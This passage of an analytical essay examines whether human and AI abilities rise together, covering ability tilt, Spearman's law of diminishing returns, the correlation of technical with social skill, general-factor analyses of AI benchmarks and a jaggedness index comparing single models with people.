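Tilt's correlation with a third test depends only on the three ordinary correlations. Suppose that the mathematics and verbal scores correlate at 0.7, and that a second mathematics test, $Z$, correlates at 0.8 with the first mathematics test and at 0.6 with the verbal one. Tilt then correlates with $Z$ at 0.2 divided by 0.77, or 0.26. A second verbal test with the reverse pattern correlates with tilt at −0.26. These invented figures are close in size to Coyle's effects, even though every correlation used to calculate them is positive. The result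 requires only that two mathematics tests correlate more strongly with each other than a mathematics test does with a verbal one.

Coyle and his colleagues also reported from twin data that tilt is partly genetic. Sorjonen and colleagues reply that the difference between a person's spatial ability and nose length is partly genetic too, because both traits are. A partly genetic difference between two traits therefore doesn't show that one comes at the expense of the other.

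Kato and Scherbaum's research on job performance seemed to offer a way out, because tilt improved their predictions even after they had allowed for general ability and one of the two specific abilities. But a prediction based on $X$ and the difference $X-Y$ contains exactly the same information as one based on $X$ and $Y$:

$$b_1X + b_2(X-Y) = (b_1+b_2)X - b_2Y .$$

The improvement could therefore come from adding the missing ability, $Y$. Sorjonen and colleagues confirmed the equivalence for all 24 combinations of four tests in data from 476 twins. Their algebra seems to rule out using tilt as evidence of investment, but it doesn't show that investment is unimportant. They agree that time spent playing the violin can't be spent on long-distance running. Tilt is also still useful for describing people, since it helps predict which field they will enter.

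Tests that follow the same children over time give a better view of investment. Bardach and colleagues separated each score into a part due to general ability and a part specific to the subject. At the start of kindergarten, the part specific to mathematics was almost zero. By fourth grade its loading had reached 0.41, which means it explained about 17 per cent of the variance in mathematics scores, while general ability explained about 70 per cent. Reading showed a similar pattern. As investment theory predicts, school seems to make children differ in ways that their general ability doesn't explain.

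Even this doesn't show that improving in one subject makes a child worse at another. The researchers used a statistical model in which the subject-specific abilities had to be uncorrelated with each other, so a child's gain in mathematics could not appear as a loss in reading. Showing a tradeoff would require giving some children extra mathematics lessons in place of reading lessons, and others extra mathematics lessons without cutting their reading lessons. If only the first group fell behind in reading, the cause would be a shortage of time.

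Interests influence how people spend that time. Bardach and colleagues give the example of a child who enjoys mathematics and practises it unprompted. Such a child should improve at mathematics but not much at general reasoning. Coyle suggests that small preferences may grow, because people choose activities that suit them, get better at them and then choose more of the same. Over a career, this could turn two people with similar abilities into a mathematician and a barrister. Neither has lost the capacity for the other's work, and one person might manage both with a much longer working life.

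### Whether the most able are more specialised

Correlations in the whole population may not hold for extreme cases such as research mathematicians and champion debaters. In the 1920s Spearman suggested that mental tests correlate less among people of high ability, a pattern now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If he was right, able people would have more distinct strengths and weaknesses than people of low ability, who would tend to struggle with everything.

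*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided them into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test, then looked at seven other tests. The main dimension those tests shared accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variance among low scorers and 36.2 per cent among high scorers. If every pair of tests correlated equally, these figures would imply correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26. Dividing the children by numerical or spatial ability gave differences in the same direction.

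Blum and Holling's review of 408 studies supports Spearman's hypothesis overall, but *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* reports that only a little more than half of those studies directly confirmed it, and concludes that the effect is probably not strong. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The general factor was stronger in the less able half at every age, but the difference was statistically significant only at age 7, mainly in girls. The American children in Bardach and colleagues' study did show the pattern. Of 34 estimates, 26 pointed to a weaker general factor at higher ability, two to a stronger one, and six showed no clear effect. Most of the effects were small.

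Some of the pattern may come from illness or boredom on the day of the tests rather than from ability. A child who is ill or bored will probably do badly on every test. Such children are more common among low scorers, and their poor results make scores on different tests rise and fall together in that group. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed in a simulation that this is enough to produce Spearman's pattern.

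If the law is real, its effect is modest. The link between abilities was weaker in the Irish high scorers but still clearly positive. These high scorers were also a broad group of schoolchildren, so their results may not extend to world champions, who are too few to test in large numbers.

### Technical and social skill

General correlations between mental tests don't settle the case of the unpersuasive engineer, because most of those tests concern words, numbers and shapes. Psychologists also test emotional intelligence by having people recognise feelings in faces, understand how feelings arise and choose good ways to manage them. Unlike personality questionnaires, these tests have right and wrong answers.

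MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, gave 688 American college students tests of emotional intelligence alongside measures of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, visual skill and recall. Emotional intelligence fit into the same hierarchy as the other abilities, as a broad ability beneath the general factor, with a loading of 0.80. If that is right, people who reason well about other things should usually reason well about feelings. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, used different tests with 830 people and found further support for a hierarchy.

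The link looks much weaker in the largest review, *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021), which combined 87 studies with 24,627 participants. Bryan and Mayer sorted abilities into those concerned with people, such as emotional and social intelligence, and with things, such as mathematics, spatial skill and abstract reasoning. They corrected the correlations for unreliable tests, which otherwise make abilities look less related than they are.

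| Abilities compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| People with people | 0.43 |
| People with things | 0.29 |
| Things with things | 0.74 |

Skill with people and skill with things are partly separate but positively correlated. Someone two standard deviations above average on a thing-centred ability would be, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations above average on a people-centred one.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. MacCann and colleagues estimated the abilities behind several tests, while Bryan and Mayer often compared individual tests, each of which also measures things specific to it. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* gives an expected correlation of about 0.60 between emotional intelligence and other broad abilities when researchers use a factor model. If two tests each had a loading of 0.7 on their broad ability, a correlation of 0.60 between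 the abilities would shrink to 0.60 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.29, between the tests. The real loadings surely differ between tests, but this shrinkage could explain much of the gap between the studies.

"People skills" also include more than one ability. In Bryan and Mayer's review, emotional intelligence correlated at only 0.23 with social intelligence, no more strongly than people-centred abilities correlate with thing-centred ones. The correlation may be low partly because some tests of social intelligence are old and very unreliable. None of these tests measures persuasion. Recognising that a listener is annoyed helps someone trying to change that listener's mind, but persuasion takes much more than that.

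The best-known evidence for a trade-off comes from self-reports. Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Empathizing–Systemizing theory of sex differences*, analysed questionnaires on empathising (recognising and responding to other people's feelings) and systemising (the drive to analyse or build rule-based systems). Among 634,955 people without an autism diagnosis, the two correlated at −0.21. Women scored higher on average for empathising and men for systemising, but the sizes of those gaps imply that sex differences account for only about −0.03 of the correlation.

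Although the sample was large, the correlation of −0.21 is weak, and one score accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variance in the other. The participants came mainly through a television documentary, "Are you autistic?", which may have attracted an unusual audience. In a second group, who answered longer versions of the questionnaires, the correlation was −0.015 and could easily have been due to chance.

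People who worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics rated themselves lower on empathy than people in other jobs did. The difference was 1.10 points, or nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. That gap is small enough that a randomly chosen person from one of these jobs would still score higher than a randomly chosen person from another job about 44 times in 100.

Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports, which may explain why their results point in the opposite direction from Bryan and Mayer's. A questionnaire about systemising partly measures whether someone enjoys taking things apart. Preferring machines to social events may well affect how people spend their time, but it doesn't mean they are bad with people. An engineer with sociable colleagues may also underrate her own social skills. If the conflict is mainly between interests, it reflects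 how people divide their time rather than any limit on what one brain can learn.

Brain imaging provides a more physical argument for a trade-off. The "opposing domains" hypothesis holds that thinking about minds and thinking about mechanisms suppress each other in the brain. The default mode network, which is active when people think about others, often competes with the control networks that support focused attention. But *A Quantitative Review of Brain Activation Maps* found that taking part in social interactions engages both. Even tasks that combined understanding people's thoughts with sharing their feelings had 24 per cent of their activation in control networks.

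Researchers disagree about where in the brain some of these processes occur. *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, which examines a region behind the right ear, describes one study that found no difference between the areas used for redirecting attention and for thinking about minds, and others that found distinct areas. In any case, suppression at one moment wouldn't imply a trade-off over a lifetime, just as a pianist who can't play two pieces at once can still learn both.

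### How rarity and selection feed the stereotype

If technical and social skill tend to go together, even weakly, one reason for the stereotype is that few people excel at two skills even when the skills correlate. Nobody has measured how persuasion correlates with technical skill as precisely as Bryan and Mayer measured other people-centred abilities, so the estimate here uses their figure, rounded to 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 1,800 is in the top 1 per cent for both skills, compared with one in 10,000 if the skills are unrelated.

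In a country of 50 million adults, that makes about 28,000 people in the top 1 per cent for both technical skill and persuasion, instead of 5,000. But half a million adults are in the top 1 per cent for technical skill, so about 94 per cent of them are not in the top 1 per cent for persuasion. Most excellent engineers will be less impressive as speakers than as engineers, even though engineering has not made them worse at speaking.

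The same reasoning applies to any group chosen for one skill. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, admits those who score in the top 2 per cent, so its members' average score should be about 2.4 standard deviations above the general average. If IQ correlated with people-centred ability at 0.29, members would average only 0.7 standard deviations above the general average on that ability. *Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Hypersensitivity in Gifted Individuals* suggests that Mensa members may be stronger with things than with people, which would be expected of a society that tests applicants only on IQ.

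Selection on both skills, which made unrelated talents look opposed in the first section, can even reverse a positive correlation. Imagine a company that adds each applicant's technical and persuasive scores and hires the top 5 per cent. Let $S$ be the sum of the two standardised scores and $D$ the difference. For bell-curve scores with equal spread, $S$ and $D$ are independent, and the correlation between the two skills is

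$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)-\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(D)} .$$

At a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the sum is 2.6 and that of the difference is 1.4. Dividing the gap between these variances by their total recovers the correlation: (2.6 − 1.4) / (2.6 + 1.4) = 0.3. If the company hires only the top 5 per cent on the sum, the variance of the sum falls to about 0.36, because everyone hired has a high total. The variance of the difference stays at 1.4. The correlation among employees is therefore (0.36 − 1.4) / (0.36 + 1.4), or about −0.6.

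Within the company, employees with more technical skill would be less persuasive on average, which would look like strong evidence to anyone working there that technical brilliance makes people unpersuasive. Employees one standard deviation above the general average in technical skill would average 2.1 standard deviations above it in persuasion, since they needed a high score to get in. Those three standard deviations above in technical skill would average only 1.1 in persuasion. Their colleagues might call them poor communicators, but someone who scored 1.1 would still be more persuasive than about 86 in 100 people outside the company.

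## Whether abilities rise together across AI models

Several large analyses since 2024 have found that AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The link between abilities looks even stronger across models than across people. The pattern is harder to interpret because companies build models in successive generations, train them on overlapping text, and test them on the same benchmarks. Any of these practices could make scores rise together.

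### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest factor analyses of language models, used published results for 29 models on 27 tasks, such as answering questions, summarising articles and solving mathematics problems. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (here, predicting the next word of a text).

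A general factor could still underlie these three, because they correlated with each other: 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. The last correlation is low enough to be chance. Later studies rarely test next-word prediction, the skill pre-training teaches directly. In the 2023 sample, models that developers had trained further to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse. The smallest of them scored about four standard deviations below average at prediction.

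Twenty-nine models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical measures. A second method grouped the tasks in almost the same way, which is somewhat reassuring. But all the models date from early 2023 or earlier.

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading, and specialised knowledge such as law and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent in people. They had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

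The subject of a test made surprisingly little difference to how strongly models' scores correlated. Scores on a mixture of algebra, statistics and econometrics correlated at 0.84 with scores on law, business ethics and philosophy. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions, probably because a few dozen questions give a noisy score.

Noise also explains some of the difference from people. A person may be tired or distracted on the day of a test, and can't answer a thousand questions in one sitting. Psychologists describe a test's precision by its reliability, the share of the variance in scores that isn't noise. If two tests both have reliability $\rho$, the correlation between the abilities behind them is

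$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\rho}.$$

Ilić and Gignac give a median reliability of 0.97 for their AI tests and suggest 0.75 to 0.80 for human tests in practice. Correcting for measurement error, with human reliability set at 0.80, raises the usual human correlations from 0.45–0.50 to 0.56–0.63 and the models' correlation from 0.73 to 0.75. This narrows the gap between models and people by less than half.

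The choice of tests may explain most of the rest. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and human verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60. After correcting for noise, that range becomes roughly 0.63 to 0.75, depending on how reliable the human tests are assumed to be. The top of the corrected range matches the models' figure, so the general factor may be no stronger in AI than in people when the tests are equally narrow.

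Two later analyses used more recent models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the factors that appear in random data. Only one factor met this test. It accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

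Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which depend on the order of the models but not on the size of the gaps between their scores. Across 17 benchmarks (15 by the count in its method notes), the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and with so few, a rank correlation of at least 0.7 would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the median over many pairs is more reliable than the figure for any single pair.

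### One number, and what it leaves out

If scores rise together this closely, one number might describe a model reasonably well. The Epoch Capabilities Index is such a number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

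$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}} .$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above, 88 per cent. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predictions as close as possible to 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

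The method assumes that a single number can capture a model's capabilities, which Ho and colleagues say "is of course not the case". Because of this assumption, the index's existence isn't evidence for a general factor, but the accuracy of its predictions is. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variance on average. The remaining errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at fixing real software and worse at working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

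Greg Burnham looked for such patterns more systematically for Epoch AI, using principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that spreads the models out most widely, and calls it the first component. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on. Take two benchmarks with standardised scores $x$ and $y$ and a positive correlation of $r$. The components are then the sum and the difference:

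$$\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\ \text{ with variance } 1+r, \qquad \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}\ \text{ with variance } 1-r .$$

When two standardised scores correlate at 0.7 across models, their sum, which measures a model's overall level, accounts for 85 per cent of the variance. The difference between them, which measures how much better the model is at one skill than the other, accounts for the remaining 15 per cent.

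Burnham's analysis had four steps:

1. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. If a model had run with several reasoning settings, he used its best score.
2. He replaced each score $p$ with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than a rise from 50 to 51.
3. He estimated missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data, giving closer neighbours more weight.
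4. He calculated the components and compared their sizes with those from random data of the same shape.

The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science, 0.23 for fixing software and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The second component barely stood out from the random data, and the others looked like noise.

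The table lists the benchmarks with the most weight in the second component.

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Do office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
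| VPCT | Predict from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model with a high score on this component is better at agentic work (using software to carry out multi-step tasks) than its general level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. In Burnham's analysis, the five models with the highest scores were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

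A larger analysis with newer models partly confirms this. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores, and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were best when each model was described with two numbers. A higher first number went with higher scores on all 133 benchmarks. Four of the five models with the highest second number were Claude models, and competition mathematics was again at the opposite end of that scale.

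This time, agentic web search was at the same end as mathematics, while coding and work with long documents were at the opposite end, with the Claude models. What the second dimension measures evidently depends on which agentic tasks the researchers include. The four Claude models were also older, from 2024 and 2025, while the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was among the five best models on the first dimension. The lean may therefore reflect a period in Anthropic's work more than the company as a whole.

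A second dimension can also come from outside the model. In agentic tests, a model works through a harness, the software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses 54 agentic benchmarks. When eight models used the same harness, the first component accounted for 73.7 per cent of the variance. When the analysis included other harnesses, that share fell to 67.1 per cent, and a second component, reflecting the choice of harness, accounted for 10.1 per cent. Some of the apparent difference in skill between two companies' models may therefore come from their harnesses.

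### Whether the general factor is fading

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has weakened as companies have begun to specialise. He compared models from successive periods on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The first component, which represents the general factor, accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent over the following six months, and 64 per cent from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear.

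The 92 per cent figure comes from a period with eight models, and the 64 per cent figure from a period with only four. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test. After subtracting each benchmark's average, the scores of four models can vary in only three independent directions, so three components must account for all the variance. Even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated and scores followed a bell curve, the first component would account for about 60 per cent of the variance on average. The 64 per cent figure is therefore about what chance would produce. It also isn't evidence that the general factor has disappeared, because four models from a population with a strong general factor could easily produce a figure this low by chance.

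The earlier figures, 92 and 80 per cent, are well above what chance would produce, but the difference between them could be due to chance. They correspond to average correlations of 0.90 among eight models and 0.73 among seven. For any one pair of benchmarks, samples this small could give both values even if the underlying correlation had not changed.

Some of the decline may come from the benchmarks. When most new models score above 90 per cent on school arithmetic, many of the remaining differences between them are noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other tests. The correlations then fall even if the abilities are as closely related as before.

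The number of benchmarks matters too. If $K$ benchmarks all correlate at $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K} .$$

At a correlation of 0.5, this formula gives 62.5 per cent for four benchmarks but only 51 per cent for 54, so high shares from four or five benchmarks are less impressive than they look. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports 73.7 per cent for 54 benchmarks, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.73, the same as in Ilić and Gignac's sample two years earlier. The eight models tested ranged from weak to strong, which helps to keep the correlation high, but the result shows no sign of a collapse in the correlation.

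### What could make the scores rise together

Scores on different tests can correlate across AI models because newer models tend to do better on all of them. Similarly, if schoolchildren of all ages were tested together, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and that models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

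Krakauer measured this effect by fitting a straight line to scores over time. A model's release date accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in school arithmetic scores and 72 per cent in graduate-level science scores. If release date were the only link between these two benchmarks, they would correlate at $\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72}$, or 0.58. He then removed the trend from five benchmarks. All ten correlations between them stayed positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the general factor.

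Models released in the same month still differ greatly in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that the dominant factor in ordinary factor analyses largely reflects model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several underlying abilities, which in turn affect scores. In this model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the abilities predicted results on new tasks better than an existing method that also accounts for size.

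Model size can't fully explain the general factor in every sample. Among the models Ilić and Gignac studied, size correlated with the factor at 0.54, which leaves about 70 per cent of the factor's variance unexplained. Even if size did explain the factor, the factor would still be real. If a larger network gets better at everything without separate work on each skill, it has something close to what people mean by a general capability.

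Shared training data and shared goals are harder to control for. Most developers train on much of the same internet text, and they know which benchmarks customers look at. A company that prepares its models for all of these benchmarks will raise all of its scores, even if the skills have nothing in common.

Differences in how much models have practised a task can make their rankings on two benchmarks look less alike. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares how models rank on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems. The rankings became much more similar after every model practised each task through a short round of reinforcement learning, so some of the original difference came from how familiar each model was with the tasks. Both tests are mathematical, though, so this doesn't show that practice would make rankings in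 mathematics and writing more similar.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how closely abilities appear to rise together. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that designers tune benchmarks, deliberately or not, to separate the best current models from one another. If a new test ranks models in an unfamiliar order, its designers may well conclude that the test is faulty. Ilić and Gignac did something similar on a small scale when they dropped questions if models that did better on the rest of the test were no more likely to get them right. Burnham suspects a bias in the other direction, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

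Social skill is almost entirely missing from this evidence. The 133 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected include mathematics, coding, vision, factual accuracy and safety, but have no category for persuasion, negotiation or understanding other people's feelings. The closest category is human preference, in which people choose the answer they like better. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compares people's ratings of conversations with standard benchmark scores and finds that one dominant dimension connects most of them. But it covers only four models, so a dominant dimension could easily appear by chance, as in the last of Krakauer's periods.

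This gap could make AI abilities look much more unified than they are. In Bryan and Mayer's review, people's thing-centred abilities correlated at 0.74 with each other but at only 0.29 with people-centred ones. If psychologists had tested only thing-centred abilities, they would have found correlations about as high as those among AI benchmarks. We therefore can't infer from the high correlations in AI whether a model that is good at mathematics will also be persuasive.

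### Why the correlations fit both explanations

Burnham's deep world, with one underlying capability, and his contingent world, where developers pay for each skill separately, both predict that scores will rise together. The two are hard to tell apart because they can lead to the same equation. In the deep world, model $i$'s score on skill $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = g_i + e_{ij},$$

where $g_i$ is the model's general capability and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that skill. In the contingent world, replace $g_i$ with $b_i$, the total effort that the developer put into the model, and let $e_{ij}$ describe how far the developer favoured or neglected that skill. If $V$ is the variance of $g_i$ or $b_i$, and $W$ the variance of $e_{ij}$, any two skills correlate at

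$$r = \frac{V}{V+W}$$

in either world. A correlation of 0.73 requires $V$ to be 2.7 times $W$. In the deep world, this means that models differ much more in general capability than in particular skills. In the contingent world, it means that developers differ much more in how much they spend than in how they divide it. The second reading is entirely plausible, given how much more the largest companies can spend than a hobbyist on Hugging Face. Adding more models or more of the usual benchmarks would make the estimate of $r$ more precise but wouldn't show which reading is correct.

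Burnham took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because a company could add a little extra skill in its favourite area even in a world with a strong general capability.

The two explanations make different predictions about a skill that no developer has worked to improve. If the contingent explanation is right, developers' total effort would not affect that skill, so scores on it should be unrelated to general capability. If the deep explanation is right, the scores should track general capability about as closely as scores on any other benchmark do. Burnham's proposed test, an unusual benchmark that no model has seen, would check this. It should compare models of similar size and age, so that progress over time couldn't explain a correlation.

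Such a study would also need far more models than most use. With 10 models, an observed correlation of 0.7 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.92, which hardly rules out the contingent world. With 30 models, the interval narrows to 0.45 to 0.85.

Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to this design when they gave ten models three tests adapted from ones psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. This favours the deep view, because few developers are likely to have trained models to search boxes for tokens.

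One version of the pattern test, which used pictures and multiple-choice answers, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. If that calculation included all ten models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the result is weak evidence for a separate ability. Developers also invest different amounts in vision, which could change how the models rank on this version even if the puzzles require a general reasoning ability. All three tests are decades old, so the models' training data probably includes descriptions of them, even if no developer deliberately trained models for the tests.

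An experiment could avoid these difficulties by changing one skill directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model on mathematics alone, leave another copy unchanged, and compare how well the two negotiate. The copies would have the same size, age and original data, so if the trained copy negotiated better, the mathematics training would be the cause.

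## How uneven one AI model is beside one person

Morris and colleagues propose the jaggedness index for comparing a single model with a single person, which even high correlations across models can't do. The index is the standard deviation of a model's standard scores across the tests in its profile. A model that scores two standard deviations above the human average on every test has an index of zero, as does one that scores two below.

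If $z_i$ is the model's standard score on test $i$ of $N$, then

$$z'_i=\max(-3,\ \min(3,\ z_i)), \qquad J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2},$$

where $\bar z'$ is the average of the $z'_i$. The first formula cuts off every score at three standard deviations from the human average. Without a cutoff, one wildly superhuman skill, such as a calculator's arithmetic, would swamp the rest of the profile. The drawback is that a system more than three standard deviations above people at everything would have an index of zero, even if its lead were modest in cookery and enormous in chess.

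Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. One is the mathematics competition from the first section, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had a standard score of 1.99. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid. People averaged 64.2 per cent on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 41 per cent, a standard score of −1.02. With only two tests, the index is half the gap between the standard scores, or 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, had standard scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its index was 0.91.

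### The same index for a person

Morris and colleagues don't calculate the index for individual people. They use group averages as the yardstick because, they note, nobody is equally good at everything. A model that matched the human average on every test would have an index of zero and would be more even than almost any real person. We need to know what index individuals would have to judge whether 1.50 is high.

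The correlations between human tests are enough for an estimate. Across the population, standard scores on each test have a variance of 1. If every pair of tests correlates at $r$, a person's average over $N$ tests has a variance of $(1+(N-1)r)/N$. The rest of the variance is the scatter of people's scores around their own averages, which is what the index measures:

$$E[J^2]=1-\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}=(1-r)\,\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

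If test scores correlate at 0.45, the lower end of the usual human range, a typical person's standardized scores have a standard deviation of 0.52 across two tests, 0.61 across three and 0.74 across a very large number. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about three times as uneven as a typical person on these two tests, and Gemini 3 Pro was less than twice as uneven.

By the formula in the first section, the typical gap between a person's two scores is 1.05 standard deviations at this correlation. If scores follow a bell curve, about 1 person in 240 would have a gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, in either direction, and about 1 in 12 would have one as large as Gemini 3 Pro's. The estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends heavily on the correlation between mathematics and visual puzzles. It would be 1 in 90 if the correlation were only 0.3, and 1 in 1,300 if it were 0.6.

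A later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, looks even more ordinary. It solved 90.5 per cent of the puzzles, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. The table assumes it would also solve all 15 competition problems, and adds an imaginary model with perfect scores on both tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index | People at least as uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 | 1 in 240 |
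| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 1 in 12 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.50 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 1 in 5 |
| Perfect on both | 2.50 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 3 in 8 |

The last row shows a weakness in the example. Scores on both tests stop at 100 per cent, so any model that keeps improving on them will end up with an index of 0.47, slightly below a typical person's, even if it is very bad at everything the tests leave out.

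As the first section noted, the example also mixes norms, comparing the models with contestants in mathematics and with ordinary people on the puzzles. Most adults would solve few or none of the competition problems, so both Gemini models would reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics if compared with them. The older model's index would rise to about 2.0, and about 1 in 8,000 people would be as uneven. The newer model's would rise to about 1.3, and about 1 in 60 people would be as uneven. Both proportions are lower than with the mixed norms. The newer model is more even in either case, but whether it looks unusual for a person depends on which norm we use for mathematics.

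### How uneven healthy people are

The choice of tests is another problem. Morris and colleagues describe their two tests as instructive because they show jaggedness in opposite directions, but the figure of 1 in 240 is correct only if researchers choose the pair before knowing where the gap will be.

Schretlen and colleagues (2003), in *Examining the range of normal intraindividual variability in neuropsychological test performance*, measured how large a gap one finds by picking out a person's highest and lowest scores after testing. They took 32 scores from each of 197 adults without significant health problems and subtracted each person's lowest standard score from the highest. The differences ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 standard deviations, and 66 per cent of people had a difference of more than 3. After the researchers removed each person's highest and lowest scores, 27 per cent still had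 a difference of more than 3.

These results are close to what the correlations predict. With 32 scores that correlate at 0.45, the average difference between a person's best and worst should be about 3.1 standard deviations. So a gap the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 3.01, is rare between two given tests but normal between the best and worst of 32. People who collect striking examples of AI failures, such as a model that wins mathematics medals but miscounts the letters in a word, are choosing from far more than 32 tasks, and a healthy adult would also look odd if examples were chosen that way.

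Some people are much more uneven than this. In savant syndrome, a person with a serious disability has one remarkable skill, often in music, drawing, memory or calendar calculation. *The Mind of a Savant* (Smith and Tsimpli, 1995) describes Christopher, who could not look after himself and did badly on non-verbal intelligence tests, but could read, write and communicate in 15 to 20 languages. Like the AI models of 2024, he was stronger in language than in other areas. But a savant typically has one strong skill and low ability elsewhere, while those models were strong at many things and very weak at a few.

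### An intelligence test with one set of norms

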